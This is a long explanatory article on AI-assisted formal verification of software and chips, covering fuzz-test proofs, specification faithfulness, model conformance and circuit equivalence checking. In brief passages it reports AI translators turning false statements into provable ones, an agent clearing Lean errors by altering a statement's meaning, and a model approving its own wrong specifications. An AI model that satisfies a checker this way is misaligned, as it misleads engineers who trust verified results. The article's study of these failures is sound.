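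A team can prove that a program agrees with its model. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company did this for part of the Monad blockchain. Its engineers first used Rocq to prove a property of a model of the rules that ensure users can pay their fees. They later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model. The first bug turned up within a few weeks, when the design was still only a written document.

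Formal models can help find bugs even without that last step. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Those bugs are real even if Opus 5.5's translation was inaccurate elsewhere, but a claim that no bugs remain would need an accurate translation throughout.

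### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

FORGE writes code from scratch, but most software already exists, and most of it has no specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem got around this by taking specifications from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to a software library. A separate tool, the fuzzer, runs the test on vast numbers of random inputs to try to cause a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously for open-source libraries.

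The people who wrote these tests had already decided how to call the library and what counts as a failure. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem by replacing "the inputs we happened to try" with "every input":

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of a list) and no failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. Claude proved theorems about normal exit for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

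The proofs concern the compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design, running in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, compared with 200,000 for the entire seL4 proof. No team of people could have written this much, though line counts are a poor measure of difficulty and a machine-written proof can be very repetitive.

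Rocq's kernel checks the 180 million lines, so nobody has to read those either. People do have to read the theorems and the models of the processor and Linux, because a mistake in any of them could make all 239 results meaningless.

Trying to prove code correct also uncovers bugs. To prove that a line of code never reads past the end of a list, Claude must show that the position being read is always smaller than the list's length. If some input makes this false, the proof can't succeed, and the step where it fails points towards the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

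OpenNET lists multithreaded programs, dynamically linked libraries and hardware faults as things its theorems don't cover. The proofs also hold only for the RISC-V version. Versions compiled for other processors include Claude's bug fixes to the source code, but the proofs don't apply to them. Code that a fuzz test never reaches has no guarantee.

### No crash is not the same as the right answer

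The faulty elevator function would satisfy a theorem of this kind, because it never crashes, never accesses memory it shouldn't, and always returns a number. Nearly all of the 180 million lines concern such properties, at least where the fuzz tests contain no assertions about the library's answers. Some fuzz tests do contain such assertions. A common one compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, so a proof of that test also establishes something about correct behaviour.

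Absence of crashes is very valuable for a library that reads files from the internet, because attackers often break in through memory errors, but a brake controller needs more. The theorem sets no deadline, so a program could take an hour to respond and still satisfy it. It also describes a program that reads one input and stops, whereas a controller runs for hours and each output affects the next input.

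A proof of functional correctness shows that a program gives the right answers, which someone must first define. Anthropic and Theorem attempted two such proofs. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python programs behave.

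The Python case shows why tests are still necessary after a proof. The proof shows that the new interpreter matches a formal description of Python, but the description can be wrong, because in practice Python's behaviour is whatever the standard interpreter, CPython, does. To test the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs with different results, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

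In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind verified the code that encrypts messages in the Signal messaging app. The properties they proved go even further beyond "no crash", since a program could run for years without crashing and still lack them. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

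Their system works much like Necula's scheme. One AI agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and people approve them. A team of other agents then searches for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. However, people have to trust the specifications and processor description that the proofs rest on. These total about 26,000 lines, three times the length of the seL4 kernel, and reviewing them carefully takes substantial work.

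### Why the proofs moved to machine code

Most verification before 2026 dealt with source code, because machine code is far longer and much harder for people to follow. These are smaller obstacles for AI agents, and a proof about machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. Verifying machine code also works for any programming language, and for programs whose developers do not want to rewrite them in a language designed for proof.

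A verified program can also be undermined by bugs in the code it depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a Lean-verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The theorem was still true of the program it described, but a proof about the complete machine code would have had to account for the runtime, which the processor also executes.

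RISC-V has a small, simple instruction set, which makes it relatively easy to model. Signal's proofs use AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in nearly all phones. x86, which most PCs and servers use, is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover everything a Linux process does while running a 64-bit x86 program. The program is statically linked, meaning that its file already contains the library code it needs, so it loads no unverified code when it starts.

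Even a compiler upgrade can change the machine code, and a proof about the old code then no longer applies. Developers of aircraft and cars rarely change compilers, so this might affect them less than most. However, they would need a trustworthy model of the particular chip in their product, and the results so far are for phone, PC and server processors and RISC-V.

### SPARK and other industrial routes

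Engineers in some industries have written code and contracts together for decades. SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada, has users in aviation, rail and air traffic control. They write contracts like the one for the elevator function directly into the program, and a tool called GNATprove turns them into queries for automatic solvers. GNATprove reads the same source code as the compiler, so there is no separate model to extract, but both tools remain in the trusted base.

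SPARK's developers distinguish several levels of proof. At the silver level, engineers prove that the program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for its type. At the gold level they also prove selected key properties, and at the platinum level they prove the full functional requirements. A project can choose a different level for each part of its software, much as the safety standards assign different integrity levels.

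The faulty elevator function would fail at the silver level. Ada treats a number that doesn't fit its type as an error, so GNATprove would require a proof that the sum fits in 16 bits. Java's conversion silently wraps the number around. The protection gained by proving "no run-time errors" therefore depends a good deal on how strict the language is. This is a reason to have AI models write safety-critical code in a strict language, even if they were trained on less of it and need more attempts.

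Another approach is to rewrite existing code in Rust, which rules out many memory errors by design. The company Runtime Verification has done this with pieces of C code from the Linux kernel. Its engineers first run both versions on the same random inputs to look for differences. They then translate the Rust mechanically into Lean and prove that it is free of a particular class of bug for every input. Testing first makes sense because it exposes most mistakes in the rewrite within minutes, before anyone works on a proof.

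The same company's work on the kernel's camera driver also shows how easily a fix can miss part of a problem. Its engineers found a bug that someone else had reported ten days earlier. When they reviewed that person's patch, they found that it left open one route to the same error. A proof that the error can't occur would have had to rule out every route.

### How quickly the benchmarks aged

Scores from 2025 support a very different estimate of what AI can prove. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, with a median solution of nine lines. In one task, the program removes the item at a given position from a list. The contract requires that the position exists, the new list is one item shorter, earlier items stay in place and later items move up by one.

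The benchmark scores code, specification and proof separately. The best general model that Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%. It completed the proof for only 4.9% in a single attempt, while a model trained specially for theorem proving did so for 11.2%. Feeding Lean's error messages back for up to 64 rounds raised the success rate to 20.1% at most and took much more computation.

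Wei and colleagues cite two other benchmarks from that period with similarly discouraging results. CLEVER required models to write both a specification and a verified program in Lean, and they completed about one of its 161 problems. DafnyComp tested programs made of several interdependent functions, and the success rate was 92% lower than for single functions.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A year after a leading model failed at 95% of VERINA's proof tasks, Claude was proving theorems about compiled programs with thousands of instructions, and a coding agent had proved the lemmas in the core of Iris. The properties differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. A proof that a long program doesn't crash may consist of thousands of easy steps, while a proof about a nine-line sorting program can require a clever idea. But the Iris lemmas were hard, and the Signal proofs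 had to connect many functions, which the models tested in DafnyComp couldn't do.

The gap between VERINA's scores for code and for specifications may last longer. Lean could report an error when o3's proof was wrong, but not when a specification was wrong. Ye and colleagues could detect bad specifications only because they already had correct ones, along with examples of right and wrong outputs for each task. A developer starting a new product usually has no correct specification to compare with.

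### What the proofs cost now

Writing proofs now takes much less human labour. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an intermediate stage, in which Claude Code could complete many complicated proof steps in Lean but needed an expert as "project manager" for the overall proof. The AI-written compiler proof also needed human guidance, from Paraskevopoulou, and was about 40% longer than the human proof that served as its template. The extra length is not a problem for the checker, but it makes the proof harder for a person to repair.

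People still have to write the requirements. Wei and colleagues had to write them for all three robots because the published descriptions were too loose or in the wrong form. The three programs needed one requirement for every 8 to 12 lines of code, with 81 for the chemical robot's 618 lines of Java. At that rate, a 50,000-line controller would need several thousand. Engineers in regulated industries already write that many, so their extra work is mostly making each one precise enough for a verifier.

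The proof also has to be updated when the product changes. With earlier methods, re-verifying seL4 after adding one new feature took about a person-year. An AI agent could in principle repair the old proof or search for a new one overnight. The checker examines every version from scratch, so a hasty repair is no more dangerous than a careful one. The contract needs more care than the proof, because a new feature often changes what the code is supposed to do.

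## When the proof is valid but the specification or model is wrong

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't confirm that the formal model matches the program that will run, or that the specification expresses what people want that program to do. Tolmach and Klaus point out that when a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, errors in the first two can go unnoticed if nobody reviews them.

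### Specifications that demand too little

In the elevator contract, the "requires" line is a precondition and the "ensures" lines are postconditions. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. If its contract has no postcondition, the verifier still checks that the function finishes and never reads past the end of the list, but it accepts any number as the result. A weak postcondition can also accept wrong results. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

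An error in the assumptions can be worse. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave a deliberately wrong piece of algebra to Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. The text claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation amounted to:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. A counterexample would need an x that makes the first part of the claim true and the second part false. No x makes the first part true, so the claim is provable, and it would still be provable with 1,000 in place of 51. When the text had the correct value, 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

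A precondition that is too narrow does less damage than an impossible one, which lets every program pass, but it is harder to notice. Suppose the elevator contract also required the sum of the angle and the change to lie between −25,000 and 25,000. The faulty first draft would then pass every clause, because its sum would never wrap around. The calling code would have to keep the sum within that range, and if nobody verifies that code, the elevators can still swing the wrong way.

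The order of "for every" and "there is" in a specification matters too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is a point x where the function's value is at least as large as at every point y. In a faulty version, for every y there is an x where the value is at least as large, which is trivially true because x can be y. An engineer could make the same mistake with a backup controller that can only brake. The specification should require that one command be safe in every situation, but with the order swapped it would require only that each situation have some safe command, which is much weaker.

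In Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, an "assume" statement makes the tool accept a fact without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements, along with lemmas that rest on unverified functions, hid weakened specifications in code that Verus still reported as verified. A reviewer can search for the word "assume", but a missing postcondition is harder to find because it leaves no text to search for.

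A specification can also leave out a whole part of the program. Besides the bug in Lean's runtime, the Lean-verified zlib implementation that kirancodes tested had a bug in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. One of the main theorems about the verified part is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, but a program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

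### What verifier acceptance leaves out

Vempaty and colleagues measure the quality of a verified program in three separate ways. The first is whether the verifier accepts it. The second, which they call binding, is whether at least one postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification file. The third is whether the specification captures what the user asked for, which they estimate with hidden tests.

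They took the first two measurements on a reproduction of a pipeline that another team had published in 2025. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny code, which a tool then converts to Python. They ran it ten times on each problem in three sets of short programming tasks:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
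| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a bound postcondition | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The pipeline's prompt largely explains the low figures. Its worked example has no postcondition, only a list of expected results for sample inputs. Dafny assumes those results during the proof and checks them when the program runs. The verifier therefore had little to prove beyond termination and the absence of certain errors.

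The 1.9% also makes the contracts look slightly worse than they are. A postcondition such as "result = 2 × x" completely specifies a function that doubles a number, but it fails the binding test because it refers to nothing in the specification file. Conversely, a definition that is true for every input would pass. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present binding as a structural check that takes less than a hundredth of a second. The finding that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition is stronger evidence, because a choice of convention can't explain it.

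The third measurement used the researchers' own pipeline, which rejects unbound postconditions and produces Rust. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On problems from *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for verified Rust, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the test code, and the figures don't separate these causes.

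Even among the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 also passed a fuller set of checks, which included running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. The other 781 gave the right answers on the tests, but their contracts failed the fuller checks, so their proofs added less than they seemed to.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with other tools. Of 7,081 AI-written programs that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks of their contracts. Some of the language models were old, and more than half of the programs that failed did so only because Verus did not prove their contracts equivalent to a reference, which doesn't show that the contracts were wrong. More usefully, the paper found that with the same language model, one pipeline got 20.6 percentage points more programs accepted than another, yet their rates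 of correct contracts differed by at most half a point. “Accepted by Verus” would therefore have told a company choosing between the two almost nothing about the quality of their contracts.

### Translating words into logic

Cornish and colleagues built a larger test from the idea behind the 3ˣ example. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as correct and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Each system under test translated both versions into Lean. A separate AI prover then tried to prove or refute each translation, since a faithful translation has the same truth value as the step it translates.

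All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to do this on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train these models to produce statements that have proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less often. The method can miss other errors because it checks only whether each translation is true or false. For example, a system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

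In a safety project, silent correction hides a mistake in the requirements. The engineer sees a successful proof and leaves the written requirement uncorrected, so the people who write the tests and the maintenance manual keep working from the faulty version.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) compares how often Lean accepts a translated statement as well formed with how often the translation keeps the statement's meaning, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could see Lean's error messages, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations and confirmed errors in 54, or 23.8% of the full set. Access to the error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in well-formed statements. However,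 an agent can clear an error message by changing what a statement means, and nearly half of that improvement failed the judges' test.

The newest models do far better. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. Of the 54 well-formed translations it rejected, a closer review found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, including on its own translations, but Zhang and colleagues had first checked the procedure against human verdicts on 69 other cases.

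These results may not carry over to product requirements. A requirement such as "slow down in good time" leaves much more for a translator to decide than a textbook statement, which its author has already tried to make precise. Even among the textbook statements, 18 of the 227 were false as printed or had lost some of their context.

Specifications for programs fall in between. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It illustrates the possible errors with a simple search program, which must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number isn't there.

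| Error in the specification | Example that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids repeated numbers | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof doesn't cover such lists |
| Allows unsorted lists | Accepts 3, 2, 3 | A correct program that relies on the sorting can't be proved |
| Doesn't allow −1 as a result | Rejects −1 when 24 isn't in the list | A correct program fails |
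| Allows any position of the number | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program can pass |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have replaced all three, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Agarwal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python code for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. A specification has to exclude every wrong answer, whereas a program only has to produce the right one.

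### Models of the wrong system

Even with a good specification, a proof is of little use if the model it covers behaves differently from the real program. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models' descriptions of eleven real software systems in TLA+, a language for model checking. Logging was added to the real code, which was then run to check whether each recorded sequence of steps was possible in the AI-written TLA+ model. The conformance score is the share of the code's actions that the TLA+ model reproduced without a mismatch.

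The models scored 80% to 100% for conformance on the simplest system, a spinlock, which makes one part of a program keep trying until another part releases a shared resource. Etcd's version of Raft was much harder. Raft is a protocol that lets several computers agree on a sequence of events even if some fail. Only one of the four language models, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a description that ran well enough for a conformance test, and it scored 7.69%.

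Those were 2025 models. The team later wrote an article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. According to daily.dev's summary of that article, average scores were nearly 100% for syntax, about 46% for conformance and about 41% for the properties each system should satisfy. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did significantly better.

Many of the errors came from models reciting textbooks instead of describing the code. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Claude, asked to describe Etcd's code, returned more or less the specification printed in the original Raft paper. One model's description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Some descriptions could enter states that the real system never reaches, which leads to false alarms. Others omitted states that the real system always reaches, which is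 more dangerous because a model checker can't find bugs in those missing states.

A blog review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that five of its seven distributed systems are variations on the same problem, reaching agreement or electing a leader. Famous published specifications exist for that problem, so an AI model may be unusually likely to recite them. A company's own brake controller has no textbook version to recite, but the model would also have no such example to draw on.

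Inaccurate descriptions can still help engineers find bugs. Even those by the 2025 models reproduced known bugs in five of the systems.

### Trying the specification on examples

The easiest way to catch a wrong specification is to run it on examples with known answers. For the elevator function, an angle of 20,000 and a change of 15,000 should give 25,000. The contract should accept that result and reject −25,000. A contract with only the first "ensures" line would accept both, so testing one wrong answer is enough to reveal the error.

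Test examples that include invalid inputs and wrong outputs are essential. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate on the Codeforces problems fell from 76.6% to 57.8% when Agarwal and colleagues added such examples to the valid inputs and correct outputs. Many of the added examples came from competitors who had tried to break each other's programs.

Wang and colleagues measured what such examples miss. They started with contracts known to be equivalent to a correct reference, made 943 small changes that left the proof valid, and ran each altered contract on its examples.

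| Change to the contract | Number | Caught | Effect if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower precondition | 394 | 391 | The proof covers fewer inputs |
| Wider precondition | 62 | 46 | The proof covers more inputs than necessary |
| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 | The contract allows wrong results |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 | The contract promises more than necessary |

The zero in the last row is the least worrying result, because Verus had proved that the code satisfied the stricter contract, so it also met the reference contract. The looser postconditions are more serious. About one in five went undetected because no example gave a wrong output that the reference contract rejected and the looser one allowed.

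Invalid examples can also fail to reveal an error in a contract if each one breaks several rules. In one task, Wang and colleagues deleted the condition that a list's stated length must be greater than zero. Every invalid example also broke another rule, such as having a stated length that didn't match the list, so the altered contract still rejected them all. A good set of invalid examples therefore includes ones that each break only one rule.

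Someone also has to know the right answers for the examples. Wang and colleagues relied on reference contracts, but when they reviewed 61 of the 762 that had looked suspicious, they found probable defects in 36. A team with a new product has to get its examples from the requirements and from people who know the machine.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing can reveal a specification that is too weak. Engineers make a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not constrain that part of the code. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) uses a similar measure to look for specifications that pass a model checker but verify nothing.

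Mutation would catch the elevator contract with the overly narrow precondition. An engineer could delete the two lines that limit the angle, and the proof would still succeed, because the precondition excludes every case in which those lines matter. Mutation also exposes impossible preconditions, because with such a precondition no change to the code can break the proof.

Some surviving changes are harmless, and a person has to identify them. For example, replacing "next > 25000" with "next >= 25000" doesn't affect the output, because the function returns 25,000 either way when the sum is exactly 25,000.

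Mutating the code doesn't reveal a mistake that the code and the specification share. For the robot that should turn 5 m from an obstacle, both the code and the contract might use 3 m. Changing the code to 4 m breaks the proof, so the contract looks strict enough. Mutation also can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both, because no code implements that requirement.

Engineers can also test a contract without using the code, by checking with the solver whether any input satisfies the precondition and whether any output violates the postcondition. Wang and colleagues ran both checks and found a problem in only 104 of the 7,081 accepted programs. The checks are worth running because they take little effort, but completely empty contracts seem to be much rarer than partly wrong ones.

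### Where the specification and the model come from

Deriving the model mechanically from the code prevents it from describing a textbook protocol instead of the one the code implements. Cheng and colleagues tried a partial version, in which a language model translated the code statement by statement and conventional program analysis helped assemble the result. All four language models then scored 100% for conformance on the spinlock, and Claude Sonnet 4's score on Etcd's Raft doubled to 15.38%. That is still very low. A translator with fixed rules, as Tolmach and Klaus recommend, should do better.

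Even a perfect translation of the code into a model would reproduce every mistake in the code, so engineers also need a separate specification. A literal translation can also contain too much detail for a model checker to handle. When engineers check a design before the code exists, they have to write the model by hand and later show that the finished code follows it.

The specification should not come from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models received a requirement and C code that violated it. A correct specification would have made the proof fail and exposed the fault. About a quarter of all attempts produced a correct specification. Among the specifications with valid syntax, about a third to a half were correct. The study classes some of the incorrect ones as "misled". More capable models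 made fewer syntax errors, but the faithfulness of their specifications did not improve as much.

This supports having one person or model write the specification from the requirements alone and another write the code. But two authors can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, much as versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Different language models may also be less independent than they seem. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 98.7% of GPT-5.2's approvals, but they don't count this as independent confirmation because different models' errors are correlated.

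### What human reviewers find

A language model can review a specification quickly but may miss errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications that it had written, even though the tests had found a concrete error in every one of them.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes how the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise 30 pages of proofs about a new protocol. The work took one to two times as long as writing the protocol paper, compared with about ten times by hand. Most of the human time went into theorem statements and definitions, which the team revised dozens of times. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there is". It also defined attackers who lacked information that a real attacker would have, which made the protocol look more secure than the theorem was meant to show. The team found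 most of these problems only after building a page that displayed the English and Lean versions side by side.

People make different mistakes when they write specifications themselves. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 80 flawed reference specifications in CLEVER, the Lean benchmark on which earlier models solved about one problem in 161. The flawed specifications may have caused some of those failures. Slips in Lean notation caused 48 of the flaws. The most common slip was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". This turns "if the list is empty, return 0" into "the list is empty and the result is 0", which no result for a non-empty list can satisfy. Claude's specifications had almost no such slips, but they often left out constraints.

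Attempting the proof can catch errors that reviewers overlook. In *KVerus* (2026), repeated failures to prove one step in an operating system's memory management revealed that the specification lacked two conditions, which a human expert added. *AuXSpec* (2026) compared review with proving on 300 problems and found that each caught errors the other missed. Of the 14 problems with specification errors, only three were caught by both. A failed proof is most useful when the specification demands something impossible or omits a necessary assumption. Attempting the proof does not expose a postcondition that is too weak, because the weakness makes the proof easier.

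Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a faithful translation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. In a safety project, such disagreement may mean that the requirement itself is ambiguous, and it is better to find that out before anyone writes the code.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI agents to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. The newest models' results on textbook statements support him. Dalal more cautiously recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and using the language model only for the proofs. That is practical for the thousand or so lines that he says a full cryptographic protocol can require. It would be much harder for the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description behind the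 Signal proofs.

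## Checking AI-generated chips, control programs and physical designs

When an AI model rewrites an existing circuit to make it smaller or faster, the old circuit serves as the specification, and a solver can check whether the two give the same outputs for all inputs. Factory control programs are harder to check because they work only if the machines they control respond as expected. Physical designs such as beams and brackets are harder still because nobody has an exact model of the metal, the bolts and the loads.

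### Proving two circuits equal

Chip designers usually describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog. The code lists the registers, which store bits, and the logic that computes their next values at each clock tick.

Suppose a circuit computes "(a and b) or (a and c)", and an AI model proposes the smaller "a and (b or c)". An equivalence checker feeds the same a, b and c to both circuits and adds a part that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. A SAT solver then searches for inputs that make the miter output 1. It finds none, so the circuits agree on all eight input combinations. If the model had proposed "a and exactly one of b and c", the solver would return a = b = c = 1, where the original outputs 1 and the new circuit outputs 0. The same method works for circuits with hundreds of inputs, although some circuits, particularly multipliers,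 can take a solver a very long time.

Registers complicate the proof because a difference in outputs may appear only after many clock cycles. The checker therefore uses induction, showing that the outputs agree after a reset and that if they have agreed for some number of cycles, they must also agree in the next one. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) sets this number to 30 and warns that bugs needing a longer sequence may go undetected.

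### How AI-written circuits score

Ghorab and colleagues used this method to grade language models. They took designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that puts many people's small circuits on a shared chip, removed one module at a time and had a model rewrite it from the rest of the design. Of the code that compiled, 95% to 97% passed the designs' own tests, but those tests were weak. The median project's tests exercised about 67% of the code and contained a single check of the results. Qwen3-Coder, the best open model, wrote valid Verilog in 87% of its answers but produced a provably equivalent module for only 23% of the 1,114 tasks.

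The 23% comes from a hard test, because the models had no written specification and had to infer each module's behaviour from the surrounding code. Without manual adjustment, the checker could confirm that a module was equivalent to itself for only 1,114 of 3,062 candidate tasks, and the researchers dropped the others.

*CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han et al., 2026) tested a newer commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model wrote Verilog directly, its circuits passed simulation on 94% of the short problems in one benchmark, but on only 50% of 168 harder problems meant to resemble industrial work. The researchers also had it describe circuits in Lean, which rejects mistakes such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one. Fewer of these circuits passed simulation (83% and 40%), probably because the model had seen much less code of this kind.

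Lean's advantage is that the model can prove that a circuit matches its specification for every input at every clock cycle. The model completed such proofs for 16 of 30 problems in a single attempt, and for 19 when it could see what remained to prove after each step. However, the model also wrote the specifications, and the proofs cover the Lean description rather than the Verilog generated from it.

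Other projects use failed proofs to guide repairs, as FORGE does for software. *FormalRTL* (2026) sends the model the inputs on which its circuit differs from a reference program in C, and has handled circuits of more than 1,000 lines. Its circuits are typically larger and slower than those human engineers design, but an equivalence proof doesn't detect this because it covers only the outputs. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes a repair loop that works from written specifications instead. The loop reliably repaired only one of six test circuits, and the causes of failure included ambiguous specifications and checks that passed without testing anything.

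Experts using the latest models have gone much further. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) presents a Rocq proof about a processor that executes instructions out of order to save time. The proof shows that programs can't observe any behaviour that a simpler, in-order design would forbid. It holds for any number of cores, which no search through a finite set of states could establish. AI agents wrote most of the proof, and one found an error in the researchers' specification. The researchers still planned each task with an agent and had to approve any change to the agreed design or specification.

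### Assertions for circuits without a reference

A new circuit usually has no older version to match. Engineers then write assertions, which are individual properties that the circuit must always satisfy. In SystemVerilog, the most common language for this, an assertion might be:

```
request |-> ##[1:3] grant
```

This means that whenever "request" is on, "grant" must come on one to three clock cycles later. A formal tool tries to prove the assertion. It also looks for a case in which "request" comes on, to confirm that the precondition can occur.

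Checking takes an estimated 60% to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). This creates a strong incentive to have AI write the assertions. The survey notes that reading the circuit's code helps a model get signal names and timing right, but the model may also copy the code's mistakes, as it may in software.

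In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such assertions catch bugs. They gave six language models the specifications of 83 real designs, kept the assertions that a formal tool could prove on the correct design, and ran them on versions of the design with one bug each.

| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proved, per design | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% |
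| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% |

Most of the proved assertions were evidently too shallow to catch many bugs. Combining three runs raised the share of bugs caught to 15–19% for these models, all of which now have successors. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) proposes using mutation testing to discard weak assertions.

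Assertions work better when the model has data from running the circuit. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and the tests they ran missed 241 of them. They ran each test with only one random seed and left out some shared tests, so OpenTitan's full suite might catch more. After removing duplicates, changes that made no difference, bugs that the tests never triggered and some others, they had 68 left.

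Claude Opus 5.5 received the specification and recordings of every signal during the passing tests, and listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the specification. It later turned the list into assertions. An assertion counted only if it failed on the altered circuit and the formal tool proved it on the original. The method confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs. Assertions written from the specification without the recordings caught only 11.

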